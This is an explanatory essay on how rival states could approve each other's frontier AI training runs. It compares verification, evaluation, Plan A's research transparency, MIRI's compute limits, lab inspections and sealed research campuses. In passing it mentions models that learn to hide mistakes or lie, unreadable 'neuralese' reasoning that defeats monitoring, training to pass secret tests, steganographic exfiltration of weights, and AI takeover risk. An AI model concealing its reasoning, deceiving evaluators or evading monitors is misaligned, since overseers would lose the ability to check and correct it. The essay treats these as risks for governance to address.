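# AI-assisted verification and neutral evaluators in the international approval of AI projects

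## What approving a rival's AI project requires

Greenlighting is a rule that an AI developer may begin a large training run, or put a finished system into use, only after the other parties to an agreement have approved it. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or makes an existing one more capable. Discussion of such rules centres on the United States and China, the two leading powers in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Each government has reason to suspect that the other will skimp on safety to get ahead, which gives it a reason to skimp too. The argument for greenlighting is that neither would have to race if each could stop the other's riskiest projects. No rival states have agreed to such a rule.

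Proposals usually use the terms approval, authorisation or licensing, and apply them to different stages of a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single national project, would give a board legal power to approve or disapprove the training of new models. *Local detours on a narrow path* discusses a plan in which national regulators license developers and allow deployment only after a valid safety case (explained below). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model. The UN board thinks this system could develop into licensing.

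To approve a project, somebody has to know a good deal about it, and the most useful facts are often the ones that the developer and its government most want to keep from the rival. A plain limit on size mostly avoids this problem. Proposals for dealing with it fall along a range. At one end, both sides publish nearly all of their research. At the other, they stop judging projects one by one and agree on fixed limits or a halt. In between, a person or machine examines the secrets and tells the other side only part of what they contain. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* lays out a similar range as a choice about openness, with four regimes from "total research transparency" to "shut it all down". It supplements Plan A, a proposed US–China deal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI.

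### From declaration to final check

A company that wants to train a model larger than any it has built would first declare where the run will take place, how many chips it will use, and how much computation it will need. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligence, suggests a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and an upper threshold of 10²⁴ in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass the monitoring threshold in about seven hours and the upper threshold in about 29 days. In the UN board's model, the chip supplier confirms the declaration before granting access, so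 a developer who rents computing power cannot simply skip this step.

Next, the developer discloses evidence. *Article IV* of a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, requires states to give an international agency checkpoints (saved copies of a model) on request, including the final one. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so this would give the agency a state's most valuable AI asset. The draft protects the state by requiring the agency to keep information about a declared run secret unless it finds a violation.

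The parties then decide whether to approve the project, but other people may judge the evidence for them. Under *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, auditors from the agency work inside high-risk organisations, and an Executive Council receives reports that leave out as much sensitive detail as possible. The council would therefore act on these reports without being able to inspect all the evidence behind them.

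Finally, someone has to check that the approved project is the one that runs. A developer could show inspectors a less dangerous model than the one it serves to customers, or win approval for a small run and secretly extend it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of mechanisms for verifying AI agreements calls this problem model identification and treats it as separate from testing a model well. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, would help, provided both sides trust the machine that computes it.

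Approval before training puts more of a developer's research secrets at risk than approval before deployment. Before a training run there is no finished model to test, so reviewers can look only at plans, smaller models, and the developer's forecasts of what the larger model will do. Much of that material consists of unpublished methods. Before deployment, reviewers can question the finished model directly and rely more on tests. A regime that wants to stop a dangerous model from ever existing has to require approval before training, even though it is harder to carry out.

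### Checking facts and judging safety

These steps involve both verification and evaluation, which require different amounts of disclosure. Verification means checking that a declared fact is true, such as whether a run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Evaluation means testing and judging what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether it is safe enough. The UN board uses "verification" more broadly, to include attesting to evaluation results. Whether a test ran on the declared model is a matter of fact, but deciding whether the score is good enough to proceed takes judgement, and two honest governments could disagree about it.

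Verification can often work from the outside. Large training runs need many chips in a few places, which the UN board says makes computing power easier to detect and measure than data or algorithms. An inspector can count chips without learning how the developer uses them. Judging risk is harder to do from the outside. An evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses frontier models for dangerous capabilities, describes the problem in *Total research transparency would be nice*. When METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, every question to the companies needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not request even a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking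 the owner about unlocked doors instead of studying the blueprints.

This is one evaluator's account, and METR has an obvious interest in more access. But the companies had agreed to take part, and a rival state would have stronger reasons to withhold information. It also seems right that someone who does not yet know what could go wrong cannot list in advance the facts that will matter. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that good safety decisions need fine-grained access to run tests and gather evidence.

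Some evaluations require little disclosure. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that evaluators today generally get "black box" access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its replies but cannot see its weights, algorithms or training data. This exposes little but gives weaker evidence. Checking a fact about training data, however, may require looking deep inside a project. Even full access would not settle every case, since MIRI judges that as of 2026 AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

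Developers would often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require an "affirmative" safety case before each new stage of development, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. How much the developer has to reveal depends on the argument. Test results might be enough to support a claim that the model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, but a reviewer would have to see the training method to assess a claim that it makes the model reliably honest.

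### What each side wants to hide

Weights are the most obvious secret, because whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. Even *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which favours publishing most research, would keep weights secret, on the grounds that leaks would make misuse more likely and greatly speed up AI projects hidden from the other parties. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, and they account for much of a leading company's advantage over its competitors.

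Data is another concern, since companies hold their customers' conversations and files, and governments may use the same models for sensitive work. Harack notes that states also fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The UN board adds that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information.

The evaluator also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. Harack calls this teaching to the test. Some questions are also dangerous to disclose, since a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations among the areas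 where cooperation could leak national security information. A pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) kept both a Google model's weights and the evaluator's questions confidential from start to finish, which shows that protecting both sides at once is possible at least on a small scale.

Weights and algorithmic ideas need different protection because they differ so much in size. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills a two-terabyte file. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes capping the information leaving a research data centre at about one megabyte a second. Sending the file at that rate would take 23 days, even if nothing else used the channel. Now suppose the secret is a rule for sending each word of a text through a few specialised parts of the network, so that the rest can stay idle. An engineer could explain it on one page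 of roughly 3,000 characters, which the same channel would carry in three thousandths of a second. The engineer could also memorise it and walk out. Slow connections and guarded hardware therefore greatly help protect weights but do almost nothing for ideas. Protecting an idea requires controlling what people remember and what reports contain, since even a one-page audit report could hold it.

States may overestimate what they would lose by letting in a rival's inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspections would change little, because staff move between companies, publish their research and share breakthroughs on internal chat, while spies and hackers could get much of the rest. This argument is reasonable for companies with ordinary security but less convincing for a well-guarded state project. Inspectors with a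 right to ask questions can also learn some things directly that a thief would have to piece together.

Fixed limits do not remove the problem either. MIRI's draft agreement (2025) lists the leaking of sensitive information through verification as one of its own drawbacks. For agreements that involve sharing sensitive information or resources, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the main constraint is that a state must believe the risk of misuse is tolerable given what the agreement brings. A state could accept a good deal of leakage on those terms, but probably not leakage it cannot estimate.

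### Who decides

The simplest decision rule is unanimity, which gives every party a veto to protect itself from projects it considers reckless. But a state that has fallen behind could also use its veto to delay a safe project while it catches up, or to demand more disclosure than is needed to judge the project's safety. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a refusal from an honest one, because while evaluation is as immature as MIRI describes, a government looking for a technical reason to object will usually find a legitimate one.

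Majority voting removes the single veto only if there are more than two parties, because two parties that disagree always tie. Someone else must therefore hold a third vote. In the LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A doubts that either power would give other nations the tiebreaker, and expects China to object to any arrangement in which it could be outvoted. This fear is understandable, since a rival and its allies could vote to let the rival train a system that the outvoted state considers a threat to its survival. That state might well leave the agreement before the training began.

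The critic objects more broadly that Plan A contains no procedure for nations to permit or prohibit a project. In the scenario, whether a training practice is allowed depends on whether a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and argued that open research, combined with each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power, would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what two governments would do if they disagreed and neither wanted to destroy the other's computing power.

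Plan A also has a different default from greenlighting. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes American and Chinese regulators coordinating to ban egregiously dangerous lines of research. If a project may continue until both regulators ban it, deadlock lets it continue, whereas under greenlighting deadlock stops it. A government that expects frequent deadlock should care about the default at least as much as about the voting rule.

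The parties could instead delegate the decision. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable. In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. Such a mechanical rule leaves little room for a political veto, but it gives great power to whoever writes the tests and sets the pass mark. Delegation can also bring back both earlier dangers, because a body that favours one side could block the other side's projects or approve projects that the other side objects to. If the body sees everything, it also holds both sides' secrets in one place.

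### Four questions for any arrangement

The same four questions apply to every arrangement for approving a project without full disclosure: what it reveals, to whom, whom each side must trust, and what the result proves.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing hardware with devices such as tamper-detecting power meters. A meter measures how much energy the chips use over time, and the rival's inspectors receive the readings. Both sides have to trust whoever built and installed the meter, and the mechanism that detects tampering. The readings can support a claim about how hard the chips worked but, as the board notes, they cannot show what the chips were computing. They might therefore help to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but they could not show that a model is safe.

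## Full openness and fixed limits: the two ends of the range

Full openness and fixed limits both avoid the conflict between judging a rival's projects and protecting one's own secrets, full openness by giving up research secrets and fixed limits by giving up the judging of projects.

### Research in public, weights locked away

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed design for openness, called total research transparency. Frontier companies would publish almost all their code, algorithms and documentation. Model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information would stay inside guarded data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle is to buy time and its second is this openness, instead of projects keeping secrets for competitive reasons.

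The design depends on two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres only run finished models from an approved list, for chatbots and most other commercial uses. Anyone may send a request, but only a model's verified output may come out, so nobody can use the connection to copy the weights. Companies train models and run experiments in research data centres, which carry more risk because they contain everything needed to produce a more capable system. Several companies would keep their research data centres together on one campus, but would still own and operate them. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make sure each company logged what it did there.

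The logs and files would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database would hold the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings. Nobody could look inside it, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Only people on the campus could read it directly.
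- The public database would record all the information that enters or leaves the campus. Anyone could ask for material from the transparent internal database, which would then become public, and the cap on outgoing data would keep the weights from slipping out with it.

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's training method teaches its model to hide mistakes. She could read the code, rent computing power on the campus, test a half-trained version of the model and publish what she found. She would have the same access as the company's staff, and she would never hold the weights.

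The main reason given for full openness is that it would improve the rules. Regulators would have to decide whether to allow a new model design, or whether a line of research adds more safety than danger. At present, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies the regulators oversee. Showing the evidence to competing companies would help, since each would readily report a rival's recklessness, but all of them have an interest in resisting rules for the whole industry. If safety cases were public, anyone could check them for false assumptions.

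The METR evaluator's account in Planned Obsolescence supports this. For months, only a few people at METR could see the companies' answers to its questions. When the group could talk to a wider circle of experts, many new considerations came up. One colleague spent three weeks testing systems inside a company and could not reveal anything, even to his own manager. Any confidential review will have this weakness to some degree, because secrecy limits how many people can spot an error.

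Openness would also make it possible to enforce rules that nobody can define exactly. Many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because a model punished for what it writes may learn to conceal what it is doing. A treaty could hardly specify how much is too much in every case, but outsiders who could watch the training, including researchers at competing companies, could object when a company broke the spirit of the rule.

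The paper also predicts that openness would weaken the race itself. Its example is "neuralese", a way of building models so that they reason in numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If every method became public immediately, a company that developed neuralese would lose the ability to monitor its model without gaining a lead. This argument is good where competitors have similar amounts of computing power, but weaker where one has far more chips, because the company that can use a shared method on a larger scale gains more from it.

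The authors accept that openness has costs. Published methods would help covert projects, and the authors roughly guess that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them. The authors still recommend openness because bad regulation worries them more than covert projects do. To limit the damage, they would slow the discovery of new methods and rely mainly on larger training runs for progress.

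### Inspectors inside the companies

Whole-lab inspection would open a company's secrets to the rival government but not to the public. Choussat and Khoja proposed it in AI Frontiers in August 2026 as a way to enforce an AI slowdown without waiting for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' frontier companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

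Choussat and Khoja think companies could arrange this quickly because they already collect the information. They write that most companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that all need logs of experiments to track their computing power. Companies would mostly just have to give inspectors permission to read these records, and AI systems could help search them for violations.

With this much access, the two governments could enforce rules that they couldn't check with power meters. Inspectors could identify the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research into stronger models. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also compare a model's abilities before and after post-training (further training of a model that has already learned general skills) and block its release if they had grown too much. This would amount to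 approving individual models, and the people deciding would see nearly everything the developer sees.

The obvious objection is that the rival's inspectors would learn everything worth copying. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway, by bribing or coercing employees, exploiting flaws in networking software, or planting spyware in hardware before delivery. They expect any country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets this way, and its rival would catch up in algorithms regardless.

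They describe ways to steal secrets but document no thefts, so the argument shows only that theft is plausible. One rough check is whether China has already caught up. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and a critic of Plan A, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. Neither figure separates the effect of better methods from that of better chips, and chips might explain the whole gap. But if unpublished methods explain even part of it, theft has so far been slow or incomplete, and giving Chinese inspectors live access to American code would make a difference.

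The argument also seems to imply that inspectors are unnecessary, since if spies could obtain nearly everything, each government would already know whether the other was cheating. Choussat and Khoja can answer that theft might be good enough for copying and still useless for verification, because the two require different amounts of information. A spy may need only one good document to copy a method, but an inspector who wants to establish that no forbidden training run took place has to see almost everything, because the one missing log could be the log of that run.

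However, this defence supports a narrower claim than theirs. The rival may well already have the ideas that are short enough to fit on a page. A complete view of how a company combines its code, data and experiments is much harder to steal, and whole-lab inspection would provide it. Inspection would probably make sabotage easier too, because inspectors who had spent a year in the data centres would know what to target. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one side refused inspection or later stopped allowing it, the other could still slow that side down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips.

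Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. That history shows that rivals can tolerate intrusive visits. But reading a company's training code, unlike counting warheads, teaches visitors a good deal about how to build the technology they are inspecting.

### What openness does to the balance of power

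Tom Davidson's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if Plan A failed. He wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. China today is well behind the United States in computing power and in its ability to find new methods. Plan A would nearly close the gap in computing power and would close the gap in methods by making them public. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has now.

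Plan A includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other side. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres and withhold the messages.

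Davidson doubts that governments would carry out this threat, since the victim of cheating would lose its own data centres in return. If they did, each country would fall back on chips it had kept in storage, and by his figures China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would still know all the published methods and, most likely, the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks that China, given its industrial strength, could plausibly end up dominant, which he fears would mean a single dictator for the whole world.

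Openness would also make dangerous methods available to anyone willing to break the agreement. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned ones at once. It would also have far more chips to run them on, because the plan lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 25 times faster. By 2040, after four, it would be about 600 times faster. These figures come from multiplying uncertain estimates, but the danger would almost certainly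 grow as chips and banned methods accumulate.

Davidson calls his worry about China "far from decisive", because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. Plan A goes further and counts catching up as a benefit, because if many companies in many countries had similarly powerful systems, no small group could control the AI that everyone else depended on. So the disagreement is largely about whether the American lead protects the world from dictatorship or could itself bring one about.

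The American lead matters to the politics of the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms is a large part of what would attract China to Plan A, and that the same concession would probably make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. One of Plan A's authors told a critic that the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The METR evaluator in Planned Obsolescence would welcome total openness but admits that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and much of the American lead, and expects the world to settle for third-party auditing.

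Davidson wants variants of the plan that do more to keep the present balance. He would start by freezing the chip supply and letting methods improve slowly, which would make protecting those methods more important. To stop covert projects from benefiting, he suggests choosing methods that need a great deal of computing power, or adapting them so closely to approved hardware that they run badly on anything else. This could work against a small hidden project but would do much less against a rival state with its own large data centres.

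### Disputes that shared evidence does not settle

In the Plan A scenario, openness quickly reveals a new technique but does not settle whether it should be allowed. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after release. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The technique could be worth a great deal of money, but safety cases rely on studying a model before release, which would no longer be enough if the model could acquire new abilities afterwards. The Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, while the American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too.

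*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is hardly a deal at all. International agreements normally include a way to settle disputes that does not depend purely on the parties' relative strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The critique argues that such a procedure would probably be hard to add to Plan A, since any version that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

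The lack of a procedure for resolving disputes might stop governments from signing, since they would be placing much of their economies within reach of a rival's weapons. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that an AI project has become too dangerous, and the experts who would have to decide often disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might even gain by claiming a violation and destroying the data centres on both sides.

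The author who replied invited the critic to propose a better structure and said the group would adopt it if it worked. The author also argued in defence that even improvised bargaining would improve on the present. This has some merit, because two governments that knew less about each other's projects would have the same disputes with worse information.

In the continual-learning dispute, both sets of regulators could see all the research but disagreed about how much risk to accept for the economic gain, so more disclosure would not have helped. An arrangement that revealed less than Plan A might therefore do just as well in such disputes, provided it established the main facts to both sides' satisfaction.

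### Counting computation instead

MIRI's Technical Governance Team takes the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft would ban all large training runs, however good the developer's safety case. The team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. The right-hand column of this table shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work.)

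| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |

The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by then. Developers have released the weights of many of these, and no treaty could get them back. The separate limit on post-training would at least stop people from making these models much more capable.

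The training limits would be hard to enforce without the cap on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more by accident. MIRI assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second each. At that rate, sixteen chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to pass the post-training limit and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap therefore protects the ban on large new models fairly well, but someone willing to wait could still use unmonitored chips to upgrade an old model.

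Each government would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Under the draft, monitors could use cameras, power readings or on-site inspectors to check how the facilities use their chips. Monitors could also restrict the connections between chips. With present methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

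Checking a project against fixed limits reveals far less than judging a safety case would. Take a data centre where a company uses 10,000 chips to run a chatbot. To check it against the limits, the rival has to learn where it is, how many chips it contains, how they are connected and perhaps how much power they draw. Some of that would help the rival estimate the country's total computing power or plan an attack, but none of it explains how the company makes its models. Suppose the company then asks for permission to train a new model, and argues that its training method will make the model honest. To judge that claim, a reviewer would need the training code, samples of the data, earlier versions of the model and the tests in which they lied. A competent reviewer could then copy much of the method.

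A limit on computation becomes less effective over time, however, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

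For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban covers training methods that work across scattered, unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Enforcing the research ban would require much more intrusion than counting chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so the number of people to watch is manageable. But to find out whether a researcher has returned to forbidden work, an official has to ask what she is working on and probably has to understand the answer. Although the ban would stop new secrets from accumulating, existing ones would stay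 valuable to any government that planned to leave the agreement and race.

The draft's rules for inspecting suspicious sites are another weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft expects to keep watching in any case.

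### Where approval returns

Even under fixed limits, somebody has to decide on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier treaty draft published with If Anyone Builds It gave this job to an international agency. A government would send the agency the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could begin, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology or safety evaluations, even above the upper limit, if two thirds of the Executive Council agreed.

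The later version, in MIRI's *International Agreement*, puts the United States and China in charge. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the training site, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. Silence now stops the project, though under the earlier draft it eventually counted as consent. The international body passes everything it learns to both governments, whereas the earlier agency would have kept it secret unless it found a violation. The head of the international body can grant exceptions, which previously needed a two-thirds vote, but either country can veto them.

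This is full greenlighting, though only for models much smaller than today's leading ones. The change also shows the trade-off in doing without a trusted third party. The earlier draft required both governments to trust the agency's judgement and its ability to keep secrets. The later draft removes the need for that trust, but each government sees the other's code and data.

MIRI's proposal reduces that drawback by restricting what a developer may do. Runs that need approval can use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors mainly have to compare the code with the list. This is closer to checking a fact than to judging safety, and the code of a developer who uses only listed techniques contains few algorithmic secrets to lose. The data may still be confidential, and although inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, they can remember what they read. Some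 judgement is also still needed, because the international body can pause a run if the model shows "worrisome" abilities or behaviour.

The same solution would not suit a frontier project, which usually tries something that is not on any list. Fixed limits would protect most of such a project's secrets, but only because nobody would judge whether the project itself was safe. They would stop a harmless run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, if someone found a much more efficient method, could let a dangerous one through at a hundredth of that size. They also only postpone the problem. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over many years, and perhaps once the world has a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Somebody would then have to examine that project's safety case.

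Fixed limits would not preserve the American lead either, and MIRI lists the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of its agreement. If the US government rejected openness to protect its lead, it would still give up much of that lead under fixed limits. It would keep its methods secret, which would matter if the agreement failed and the race resumed. Openness would give up that secrecy permanently, but it would let reviewers examine a project thoroughly.

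A middle option would have to offer both governments more than either of these bargains does. Somebody would need to examine a new method closely enough to find a danger its developer had missed, without revealing the method to the rival. Both governments would have to accept that person's conclusion, even though at least one could not check the evidence behind it.

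## Auditors inside a sealed research campus

The AI Futures Project prefers full openness but also sketches two arrangements in which only a small group would see a company's methods. Both put the researchers, their chips and a team of American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded boundary. Under filtered transparency, people may come and go, and reports may leave once both sides approve them. Under algorithmic security, people must stay inside and may not send anything out.

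### What may leave the campus

Suppose a company has found a way to train models with half the usual computation and wants to use it for its next large model. Under filtered transparency, auditors from both countries would read the code, question the researchers and test early versions of the model. They would write a report on what the model can do and anything in its design that affects safety. Both sides would have to approve the report before it left the campus, and they could redact parts of it. If the project went ahead, the finished weights would go to the inference data centres over a connection fast enough to carry them. Researchers could also go home. Information could enter the campus freely, so a government could send its auditors questions or advice from outside experts.

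How much outsiders learn depends largely on the redactions. Filtered transparency with few redactions is close to total research transparency, but when there are many, methods still get out mainly through what people remember.

Algorithmic security is meant to prevent people from carrying algorithms out in their memories. The AI Futures Project thinks people who regularly entered and left would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments, so researchers and auditors would have to live on the site. They could not send out even a redacted report, and only model weights would leave. Nobody outside would know enough to oversee the project, so each government would be "handing off trust" to the auditors inside.

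It isn't clear how a government would find out what its auditors had decided. Taken literally, the rule would block even the word "approved", and officials would learn the decision only by seeing whether a new model arrived at the inference data centres. A workable version would need to let the auditors send at least a short, fixed message. The AI Futures Project also requires every design to let the United States and China verify their agreement without relying on trust. Algorithmic security removes the need to trust the rival only if each government trusts its own auditors completely, possibly for years, without being able to question them.

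The public could use the finished models under either arrangement. The AI Futures Project thinks direct use may be the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from it than from published test results. An academic who had never seen the training code could catch a released model lying. But she could test the model only after the auditors had approved it, and she might never be able to test the AI systems that do AI research. Under total research transparency, those systems stay on the research campus because they need direct access to its chips, and they would probably stay on a sealed campus for the same reason.

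### What a cap on outgoing data can protect

A sealed campus could cap outgoing data at about one megabyte a second, the same limit as under total research transparency, with an exception for approved transfers of weights. At that full rate, sending a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 11.6 days, while sending a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method would take a twentieth of a second.

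A thief probably wouldn't get the whole channel, because users in the original design bid for bandwidth at an auction. A thief who bought one per cent of the bandwidth would need more than three years to send the weights but only five seconds to send the method. Even if the cap were a thousand times stricter, sending the method would take only 50 seconds of the full channel. A cap low enough to stop methods from leaving would also block any useful report.

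The cap protects small models less well. A model with ten billion one-byte weights could be sent out in under three hours using the channel's full capacity. Even for the trillion-weight model, the cap mainly gives guards time to notice a theft, since about 31 copies could be sent out in a year of uninterrupted use. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the cap as one of several layers of defence.

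The AI Futures Project also worries that approved reports could contain copies of the weights hidden by steganography, which means concealing data in an innocent-looking text or image. Such hidden messages are a serious threat to methods but hardly any threat to the weights of a large model. Suppose the auditors released a one-megabyte report every month and a spy hid data in one per cent of it. The spy could get the 50-kilobyte method out in five months, but the trillion weights would take more than eight million years. Even if the reports were a thousand times longer, the weights would take more than 8,000 years.

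### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these very rough best guesses, says that its members are not security experts, and would like security experts to make their own forecasts.

The estimates depend on what algorithmic progress consists of. A researcher can explain a new network design or a better optimisation method to a colleague, who can then use it elsewhere. Huge libraries of training tasks, software built around particular chips, and methods that only work with a great deal of computing power are harder to transfer. This would explain why about a third of progress would not spread even if companies published nearly all their research.

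Filtering saves 20 percentage points compared with openness, and algorithmic security saves another 33. The main difference between the two sealed designs is whether people may leave, so the estimates imply that keeping people in would protect more than keeping documents in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, provides some independent support for this. It draws on consultations with 20 experts on AI and security and lists 44 ways to steal methods or weights. The experts consistently gave the highest priority to spying through people, which includes drawing information out of employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. The report does not estimate what share of progress would leak, so it supports the direction of the AI Futures Project's figures but not their size.

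Some methods would probably leak even if nobody on the campus talked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it, and that outsiders can work out others by watching how it behaves. Both sealed designs send weights to inference data centres and let the public use the models, so neither could prevent such leaks entirely.

A leaked method matters most to a project that is short of chips. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the whole world has about 200 million. The table shows roughly how much leaks would help such a project after five years if it discovered nothing itself. It lists how many chips the project would need to do the work that leaked methods make possible, using only the methods available at the start.

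| Design | Share that leaks | If methods become 3 times as efficient each year | If methods become 1.5 times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 20 million chips | 1.9 million chips |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 6.6 million chips | 1.3 million chips |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.1 million chips | 0.7 million chips |

The slower rate is only an illustration. The recent rate is roughly threefold, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and at that rate the methods would triple in efficiency five times. Under filtered transparency, the covert project would get 47% of this progress, or 2.35 triplings, making each of its chips about 13 times as useful.

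The choice of design makes a great difference to a covert project if methods improve quickly, but much less if they improve slowly. A covert project would gain less from full openness at the slower rate than from filtered transparency at the faster one. This supports the AI Futures Project's plan to slow the discovery of new methods. If governments could not slow discovery, algorithmic security would be much more valuable.

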